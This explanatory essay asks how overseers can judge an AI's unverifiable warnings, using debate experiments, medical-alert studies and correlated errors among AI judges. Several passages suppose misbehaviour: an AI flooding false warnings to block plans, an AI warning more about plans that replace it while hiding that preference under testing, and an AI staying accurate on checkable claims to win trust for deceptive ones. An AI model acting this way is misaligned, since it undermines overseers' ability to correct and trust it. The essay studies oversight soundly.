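Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and a bad schedule might break only one of them. A reviewer who checks one requirement at random has a one in 100 chance of picking the broken one. If the reviewer does each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would need to pass more than 300 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%, while going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks.

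Checking a simulation of thousands of components one at a time is more like checking the schedule than checking the multiplication. It would help if the AI could restate its forecast so that a small test would probably catch an error anywhere in it, but nobody has a general way to do this for claims about the world.

Zhang and colleagues take *q* and *c* as given and did not test any people. In one worked example, five quick checks of a multiplication meet their targets for both kinds of error, but one attempt to redo the whole calculation does not. This result depends on how tiring they assume each task to be. If the assumed difficulty of the full calculation is halved, it meets the targets too. They also report that when William Saunders and other researchers asked different people to judge separate steps of an argument in 2020, verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined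 verdict was unreliable.

In simulations with AI judges, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge each answer up to 12 times. It accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when Sonnet was told that the judge was a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, which suggests that asking more questions helps little when the judge can't tell good replies from bad ones.

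### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on checking work they could not have done themselves. McAleese and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people usually finding it faster and easier to evaluate an AI's output than to produce a good one. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, has argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, including research. A scientist can often recognise a good idea that took someone else years to find. If he is right, people could safely use a great deal of work from AI systems more capable than they are.

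John Wentworth, another researcher on AI safety, objects that people tend to notice only the flaws they know to look for. One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks into other rooms to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and give it good reviews without noticing the leak. They can evaluate it for as long as they like and still miss the problem, because they do not know to look for it.

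Some of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. Confirming a flaw can be very easy, as with the folder called "/safedir-private". Showing that a program has no flaws means ruling out every way it could fail, which can be harder than writing the program. Christiano's position is strongest when someone else can find the flaws and point them out, as debate and AI critics are supposed to do. Wentworth's objection applies when nobody involved knows what to look for.

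The experiments give each side some support. Experienced programmers who spent nearly an hour checking code missed many of the hidden bugs, and CriticGPT found more than they did. But Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which AI models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve from scratch.

How the adviser writes also affects how hard its work is to check. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to pass simple tests made its faulty programs harder to read. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and others trained models in a 2024 experiment to write solutions that a weaker AI could verify, and people working under time pressure also found these solutions easier to check. Developers might therefore be able to make checking easier by rewarding easily checked work during training.

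### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case because a computer can check an entire proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The author has to write in a formal language, but readers need not follow the proof, and the author's persuasiveness or dishonesty does not affect the check.

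In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a formal proof brings *q* close to zero in a single check, and the computer does nearly all the checking. The proof can be thousands of pages long without making the reader's task harder. This nearly solves the problem Irving and colleagues raised in 2018 of how people could judge a vast proof in unfamiliar mathematics.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. For example, Lean's counting numbers have no negatives, so Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 and will accept a proof that subtracting a larger number from a smaller one always gives zero. The proof is valid, but someone who read the statement as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false. Statements in advanced mathematics can depend on dozens of definitions, and checking that each one is right takes an expert. The reader also has to check that the proof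 does not assume something it should have proved.

A proof also establishes only what follows from its assumptions. Given a formal description of the grid company's equipment, a proof might show that the company's software never sends contradictory commands to the same switch. The engineers could rely on that result without understanding the proof, but they would still have to check whether the description matched the real equipment. No proof could establish whether customers will use electricity the way the blackout forecast assumes.

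## How warnings differ from the questions in the experiments

In most of these experiments, people chose between answers to a question whose correct answer someone already knew. The grid company's AI has warned of an event up to two years away, and the engineers would have to give up a plan they want if they acted on the warning. The table compares such a warning with a typical test question.

| | Test question | Warning | Effect on judging |
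|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually a settled fact | A future event | Harder, unless some predictions come due early |
| Feedback | Researchers know the answer | Overseers who heed it may never learn if it was true | Harder, because they cannot learn from mistakes |
| Share of claims that are true | Often 50% or 75% | Possibly very low | Harder, because people miss rare cases |
| Cost of the two errors | Equal | Unequal | No easier to judge, but sometimes easier to decide |
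| What the judge wants | Usually just the right answer | To go ahead with the plan | Harder to accept a true warning |
| Opposing adviser | Present in debates | Absent unless someone appoints one | Harder |
| What the judge lacks | Mostly facts | Possibly the concepts too | Harder, and largely untested |

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can tell an AI's true warnings from its false ones when they cannot check its reasons. The nearest evidence comes from medical alerts and from people approving the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

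### Finding out whether a warning was true

A warning that a blackout will happen next year can't be checked against existing documents, unlike a claim that a Concorde crashed on a commercial flight. The engineers could still test part of the forecast if the same simulation predicted something sooner, such as the load on a particular power line next week.

If the company acts on the warning, the predicted blackout will not happen whether the warning was true or false, so the company loses the best evidence for judging it. The company gets a clear test only if it dismisses the warning, and if the warning was true, the blackout will then happen.

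This one-sided feedback also affects automatic methods of deciding how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, designed a system in which several overseers score each action an AI proposes and compare it with a safe default, such as doing nothing. The overseers in their tests were AI models and simple rules, not people. The system subtracts a penalty from the action's usefulness, and the penalty grows as the overseers' scores for the action move away from their scores for the default. A number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. After each action, the system updates it:

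new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the outcome was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5%, a harmful outcome raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless outcomes offset one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that this rule keeps the long-run rate of harm near or below α.

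If the grid company set its level of caution this way, it would record a harmless outcome every time it heeded a warning, and would become slightly less cautious even if the warning had been true. It would learn that it had become too lax only when something went wrong. That may be acceptable for small software errors, but not for blackouts. The proof also assumes that enough caution eventually prevents harm, which would be false if the old control software were unsafe.

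### When true warnings are rare

An AI that reviews every plan might raise many concerns a year, few of them about real disasters. People tend to miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. When students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students did even worse, as happens when the typical voter is usually wrong.

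Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because if nine in ten cells are harmless, a doubtful one probably is too. But it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Practice with more true cases may help. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues used a medical labelling platform where 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these when half of the images they got feedback on were cancerous, rather than 20%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI agent's work to check whether its overseers catch them. A company could likewise plant warnings with known answers among the real ones. But the engineers would learn from the planted warnings only if true warnings shared some feature they could recognise, as cancerous cells do.

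Attention may also fade quickly after a scare. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single blackout might not keep engineers alert for long.

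### What a verdict adds to the odds

Bayes' rule also applies to a judge's verdict on a warning. Let *h* be the share of true warnings that the judge accepts and *f* the share of false ones. If the judge accepts a warning, then

new odds = old odds × *h* / *f*.

If the judge rejects it, the old odds are multiplied by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*) instead.

Suppose one warning in ten is true, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The table uses two accuracy figures from human judges in debates, 57.6% for questions about unfamiliar technology and 84% for stories with certified quotes. It assumes that each judge is as likely to accept a false warning as to reject a true one.

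| Judge's accuracy | *h* / *f* | Chance the warning is true if the judge accepts it | Chance it is true if the judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 1.36 | 13% | 7.6% |
| 84% | 5.25 | 37% | 2.1% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured either accuracy on warnings, and the 10% is invented.

The engineers also need to decide how likely a blackout must be before they stop. If a blackout would be 20 times as bad as giving up the plan, and stopping would certainly prevent it, they should stop whenever its probability exceeds 5%. With the weaker judge, the risk is still 7.6% after a rejection, so they should stop whatever the verdict and need not ask for it. With the better judge, a rejection lowers the risk to about 2%, so they can go ahead.

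The harm from relying on the weaker judge appears when the decision is repeated. If giving up a plan counts as a loss of 1 and a blackout as a loss of 20, the average total losses over 1,000 warnings, 100 of them true, would be as follows.

| Policy | Plans given up | Blackouts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Follow the weaker judge | 439 | 42 | 1,287 |
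| Stop at every warning | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow the better judge | 228 | 16 | 548 |

Following the weaker judge is better than ignoring the warnings but worse than stopping every time. The weaker judge's verdict is useful only if the threshold for stopping is between 7.6% and 13%, compared with about 2% to 37% for the better judge.

The decision changes again if only one warning in 100 is true. If the weaker judge accepts a warning, the probability that it is true rises to about 1.4%, so the engineers should go ahead whatever that judge decides. If the better judge accepts it, the probability rises to just over 5%, which is barely enough to justify stopping.

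### Approving an AI agent's actions

An experiment on AI agents shows why the model needs both *h* and *f*. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it proposed to send contained the raw invoices. The agent had built the file several steps earlier, so the request itself looked harmless.

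With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps and the user's original instructions, they approved 32.5%. A display that combined the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence lowered approvals to 24.2%, although the improvement over the log was uncertain. Approvals of harmless actions also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the consequence statement.

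If people kept these habits when only one action in ten was forbidden, an action they refused would have about a 37% chance of being forbidden with either the ordinary prompt or the consequence statement. But an action they approved would have a 6.2% chance of being forbidden with the ordinary prompt and a 3.0% chance with the consequence statement. If a risk of up to 5% were acceptable, only approvals given with the consequence statement would be safe enough to act on.

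The consequence statements worked somewhat like warnings, but all of them were correct. Participants could trace each one to recorded events and did not have to decide whether the source was wrong. Only 20 participants saw each display, and the researchers describe the results as exploratory.

### How doctors respond to alerts

Hospitals have long used software that warns experts about their own decisions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another one. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and do not use modern AI. Doctors can usually override an alert and keep the order.

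Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often justified an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

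When doctors override many alerts, the doctors may be careless or the alerts may be poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both possibilities for 382 alerts in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded well.

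| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was appropriate (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was inappropriate (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors heeded 46% of the appropriate alerts and between 2% and 4% of the inappropriate ones, depending on how one counts the six unclear cases. The ratio *h*/*f* was therefore between 12 and 20, far higher than for either judge in the worked example. The doctors could tell the alerts apart because they knew things about the patient that the software's rules ignored.

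Yet the doctors still missed more than half of the appropriate alerts. Their responses were right 92.4% of the time, but overriding every alert would have been right 92.7% of the time. When true warnings are rare, overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether people catch them. Park and colleagues chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the figures do not describe alerts in general. The reviewers often disagreed with one another before discussing the cases.

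Repeated false alarms may explain some of the misses. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors can get into the habit of overriding alerts and overlook the ones that could prevent harm, which is known as alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes earlier research which found that the more alerts doctors saw during a visit, the less attention they paid to each.

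People who supervise AI agents may develop the same habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that software workers may keep approving requests because they need to finish their work, so repeated approval does not show that they trust the agent.

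The override rate can also make doctors look more dismissive than they are. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or talk to the patient. They were waiting for more information before deciding, which most of the experiments with test questions did not allow.

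Alerts can also improve care even when doctors ignore many of them. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Most of the studies were of low quality, and only eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit.

### Alerts from a language model

The closest direct evidence on AI warnings comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave about half of 106 clinicians a tool that used GPT-4o to review their notes during each visit. A red alert meant a serious safety concern. The clinician had to acknowledge it but could leave the decision unchanged. The tool also ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown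 them.

At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda found the alerts were generally good. It made the tool faster, had colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

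Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits from after coaching began, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The researchers found no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better.

Clinicians who were compared by how often they satisfied an AI could have learned to heed false alerts as well as true ones. Errors fell, which suggests that heeding the alerts helped more than it hurt. But the alerts were often wrong. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one. OpenAI made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

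These clinicians were in a much better position to judge warnings than the grid engineers, because they could read the AI's reason, examine the patient and order a test. True warnings were also common, since the first alert was red in 45% of visits at the start. The study shows that experts may ignore good AI warnings, even ones they can check, until their organisation pushes them to respond.

### Warnings that people do not want to hear

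Judges have no reason to want a particular answer to most test questions, but the engineers would like the blackout warning to be false. The Nairobi clinics had a mild version of this problem. An early version of the tool gave its advice as patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to them and found it uncomfortable to change the plan. Penda moved the alerts earlier. The grid company could do the same by asking for the AI's review before signing a contract for the new software.

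Past success can also make a warning easier to dismiss. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), although they could not observe the problem directly. The published counts work out to an acceptance rate of 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a drug and 40% when the patient had taken one before.

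Some of those doctors may have reasoned well, because a patient who has tolerated a drug is less likely to react badly to it. But a few safe months are weak evidence against a rare danger. If the new grid software had passed a six-month trial, the engineers would find the warning harder to believe, even if the predicted blackout depended on conditions that occur once in several years.

Overseers may also have a personal stake in the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends that nobody who benefits when an AI's output is approved should oversee it. At the grid company, the manager whose bonus depends on installing the software should not decide whether to heed the warning.

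A warning is sometimes more believable because it is unwelcome. If developers trained an AI on its overseers' approval, it had an incentive to tell them that their plan was safe, so a warning from it would be stronger evidence of danger than the same warning from an AI rewarded for finding problems. For the same reason, its silence would be weak evidence of safety.

Nobody is normally responsible for arguing against a warning. The engineers and the software supplier will probably look for faults in it, but there may be no one equally skilled to defend it. The company could assign two AIs to argue for and against the warning, though the debates about unfamiliar technology suggest that this would protect the company from a false warning better than it would help a true one be believed.

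### When the overseers lack the concepts

A doctor who sees an alert about kidney function already knows what kidneys do and needs only a fact about the patient. The engineers may lack the ideas needed to understand the blackout forecast, and even an honest AI might be unable to explain a pattern it had learned to recognise.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an ideal called informed oversight, in which overseers know everything the AI knew when it produced its output, including reasons it cannot explain. These overseers could tell whether the AI was hiding something, but informed oversight does not cover harm that the AI failed to foresee. At the grid company, it could expose an AI that knew its warning was false, but it would not reveal that an honest AI had misunderstood how the grid works.

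No experiment has measured *h* and *f* for people in this position. If the engineers could not tell true warnings from false ones at all, the two rates would be equal and their verdict would provide no information about whether a warning was true.

### Whether overseers can pause without understanding

Pessimists expect this to happen with very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that people cannot tell by inspecting such a system's output whether the consequences will be good. If the same is true of warnings, corrigibility may leave the final decision to people who have no good way of making it.

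Supporters of corrigibility often use examples without this problem. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) argues for making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In one example, an AI installs a new algorithm for factory robots as instructed, then tells its overseer that greater efficiency may mean more defective products. A factory manager can weigh that report because he or she knows what a defective product is, but the grid engineers cannot weigh the blackout simulation in the same way.

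Other doubts concern corrigibility itself. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it is still an open question whether anyone can build it into a system capable of resisting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which supports corrigibility, warns that people could use an AI's openness to correction to turn it from socially beneficial goals to private ones, so much depends on who may correct it.

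The main reply to the pessimists is that overseers can stop a plan without understanding why it is dangerous. In the worked example, the engineers should stop whenever the risk exceeds 5%, even if their own verdict adds no information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly describes a shutdown button as something to use when every other assurance has failed. People may have to press it before they know what went wrong.

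A warning that stops people can also stop them when they should go ahead, as a hospital trial in Philadelphia showed. To prevent doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, researchers gave some of them an alert that was very difficult to override. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that doctors responded as intended to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the alert did not make doctors better at recognising exceptions, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of the four came to harm.

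A fixed rule to stop after any warning would also let the AI block any plan, and the AI could learn to exploit this. Suppose an AI with its own reasons to block plans issues so many false warnings that only 2% of its warnings are true. The company would then give up 50 plans for every blackout it prevented. If a blackout is only 20 times as bad as a lost plan, the rule would do more harm than good. The company might not easily notice, because it would never carry out the plans and find out which warnings were false.

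A temporary pause costs less, but it helps only if the company learns something from it. Let *c* be the cost of the delay, *L* the cost of the blackout and *r* the chance that an investigation reveals a true danger in time. If the company will otherwise go ahead, and the investigation never condemns a safe plan, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of a blackout is greater than

*c* / (*r* × *L*).

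Suppose that a month's delay costs a tenth as much as giving up the plan, and a blackout costs 20 times as much. If the investigation has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, the engineers should pause whenever the risk of a blackout exceeds 1%. If it has only a 5% chance, the threshold rises to 10%. A pause is therefore most useful when the engineers can run a test or consult someone who understands the simulation. If nobody can learn anything in a month, the company will face the same decision when the month ends.

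People may also find it hard to stay undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw an AI's advice were much less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them only slightly more willing. Overseers who plan to pause when they cannot judge a warning may need to agree beforehand on that rule and on what would end the pause.

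## Trusting the adviser when the argument cannot be followed

Engineers who cannot follow the blackout forecast can still ask whether the AI that made it deserves their trust, as people do with doctors and mechanics. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice who lacks the time or ability to become an expert can choose between two experts who contradict each other.

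Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called this kind of reliance blind. Goldman replied that people who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified assessors think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right. He wrote only about human experts, and some of this evidence is weaker when the expert is an AI.

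### How the adviser argues

An argument can convince a novice directly if the novice accepts its premises and sees that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks this is seldom possible, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot find out whether they are true. But even a novice who doesn't understand two experts' objections to each other can notice whether they are answered. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more.

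A novice who relied on this sign would trust the wrong adviser in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, because the dishonest adviser seems to win those exchanges.

Goldman is more doubtful about quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner. Developers create a similar incentive when they train an AI on people's approval. An AI can also reply instantly and fluently whether or not it is right.

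### Whether other advisers agree

The grid company could ask a second AI about the blackout. Goldman shows when a second opinion should count, using Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and the novice then learns that expert Y believes it too. The odds that the claim is true should change by this factor:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / (chance that Y agrees with X if it is false).

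If Y is a devoted follower of a guru, X, then Y agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same holds if Y agrees with 80% of X's true claims and 80% of X's false ones. David Coady, another philosopher, objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

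Developers train AI models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may make the same mistakes without copying one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Such matches were more common between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

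Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure starts from the fact that accurate models agree often just because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The basic formula removes this expected overlap:

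similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If the observed overlap were 91%, the similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to each answer. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so the trend may differ for long forecasts.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On one test the models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

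A short calculation shows what this does to a second opinion on a yes-or-no question. Let *e* be each adviser's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

*e*² + ρ × *e* × (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 8% and ρ at 0.56, both advisers are wrong 4.8% of the time and both are right 88.8% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. The table also includes a much weaker second adviser, given the average accuracy of the small open models in the same study and their average error correlation with the leading models.

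| Second adviser | Chance that the first adviser is right if the second agrees |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Right 92% of the time, independent errors | 99% |
| Right 92% of the time, error correlation 0.56 | 95% |
| Right 66% of the time, error correlation 0.07 | 94% |

Agreement from the weak model is almost as informative as agreement from another leading model, because the weak model makes different mistakes from the first adviser. But the two would disagree about a third of the time, which would often leave the engineers unsure.

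Adding more advisers of the same kind soon stops helping. The researchers estimated that the three leading models provided as much statistical information as 1.41 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that figure above 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with all nine AI judges wrong together on 5.1% of items.

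As with panels of human judges, a majority vote among models can reject a correct answer that some of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Evidence on forecasts is closer to the blackout warning. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. But all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If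 the grid company's AIs shared this tendency, a second one might well confirm a false warning.

### Ratings from assessors

Degrees, licences and professional ratings let novices rely on the judgment of people who can assess experts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because assessors certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the assessors accept. The closest equivalents for an AI are benchmark scores and reports from outside testers. A benchmark score measures agreement with an answer key, so it covers only questions that someone has already answered.

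Assessors increasingly use AI models to grade, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

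Human specialists in grid simulation would be better at assessing the blackout warning, if any of them could follow it. If none can, they could still certify the parts they understand, such as the data the AI used.

### What the adviser has to gain

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew no chemistry could still have taken the sponsor into account.

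The grid company can make the same check on the AI's developer, which might sell a rival control system. The AI's own aims are harder to establish. People can guess much about a human expert's interests because most people want similar things, such as money and a good reputation, and because jobs and investments leave records. An AI's aims depend on its training, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that faulty training may lead it to pursue different goals from its user's. If the engineers ask the AI what it wants, they cannot check its answer either.

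To help decide whether to trust the AI, the company could ask what the developer rewarded during training. It could also have the AI review two versions of the plan that differ only in whether the AI would be replaced. If the AI warned more often about the version that replaced it, the engineers would have good reason to distrust it. If it did not, they would learn less, because an AI that recognised the test could hide its preference.

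Asking a second AI would not reveal a bias that both share. Goldman raises this problem for whole professions, such as a research field that exaggerates its findings to win funding. Developers who reward similar behaviour could give their models similar biases.

### Learning from a track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. But a novice who doesn't know enough to tell whether the expert is right now also seems unable to tell whether the expert was right in the past.

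He answers that a claim can be impossible for a novice to check at one time and easy at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something they do not.

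The engineers may never be able to check the blackout warning, so they would have to judge the AI on other predictions. Goldman's account suggests choosing predictions that are hard to get right by luck. Someone guessing could easily get a yes-or-no question right, but would be unlikely to pick the right medicine from tens of thousands. So the engineers would learn more from asking for the exact load on each power line next week than from asking whether any line will fail.

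Testing the AI on past blackouts would be quicker, but its training data may include how they turned out. Spiro flagged 27% of his forecasting questions as ones whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data.

### Whether people use the record they have

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's track record. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" AI always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation measured how much influence the AI had after the first four.

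| Did participants learn the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by the helpful AI | Persuaded by the unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

People learned which AI to trust only when they got feedback. Those who got none did not learn to distrust an AI that had been wrong every time, even though they could talk to it at length. Trust also tended to start high and fall after errors, instead of growing as the AI showed it was reliable.

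People who get no feedback may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who never learned the right answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, while the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Engineers who judged the AI this way would trust it least when it warned them against a plan they liked.

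### Why past success may not carry over

Suppose the AI makes 300 predictions about next week's loads and gets all of them right. If its errors were independent and it had more than a 1% chance of error on each prediction, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that it will predict next week's loads well. They have learned much less about how reliable its blackout forecast is, because blackouts may depend on rare combinations of failures that never occurred in the weeks it was tested on.

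People expect related abilities to go together, as they usually do in a human expert. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it succeed at the multivariable kind would wrongly trust it with the easier single-variable kind. They collected 18,972 judgments in which people saw a model's answer to one question and predicted whether it could answer another. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

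An AI's errors can also mislead people about how much to trust it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people lowered their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. An engineer who saw the AI make a simple arithmetic mistake might then dismiss a sound forecast.

Training could make an AI's accuracy differ more between questions people can check and questions they can't. Developers can reward an AI for being right only when someone can check its answers. On other questions they may have to reward answers that people find convincing, which can make errors harder to spot, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed. The AI might then forecast next week's loads accurately but give forecasts for the next two years that are persuasive without being accurate.

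An AI trying to mislead the engineers would also have a reason to be accurate whenever they could check its claims, since this would make them more likely to trust it when they couldn't. So they could not tell from a perfect record whether the AI was honest.

### The comparison with doctors and engineers

The case for relying on such indirect evidence is that people could hardly live without it. Patients take medicines whose chemistry they do not understand, and the grid company depends on equipment whose designs its own engineers have never fully checked. If they may trust a manufacturer because of its tests and record, it seems unreasonable to require them to understand all of an AI's reasons.

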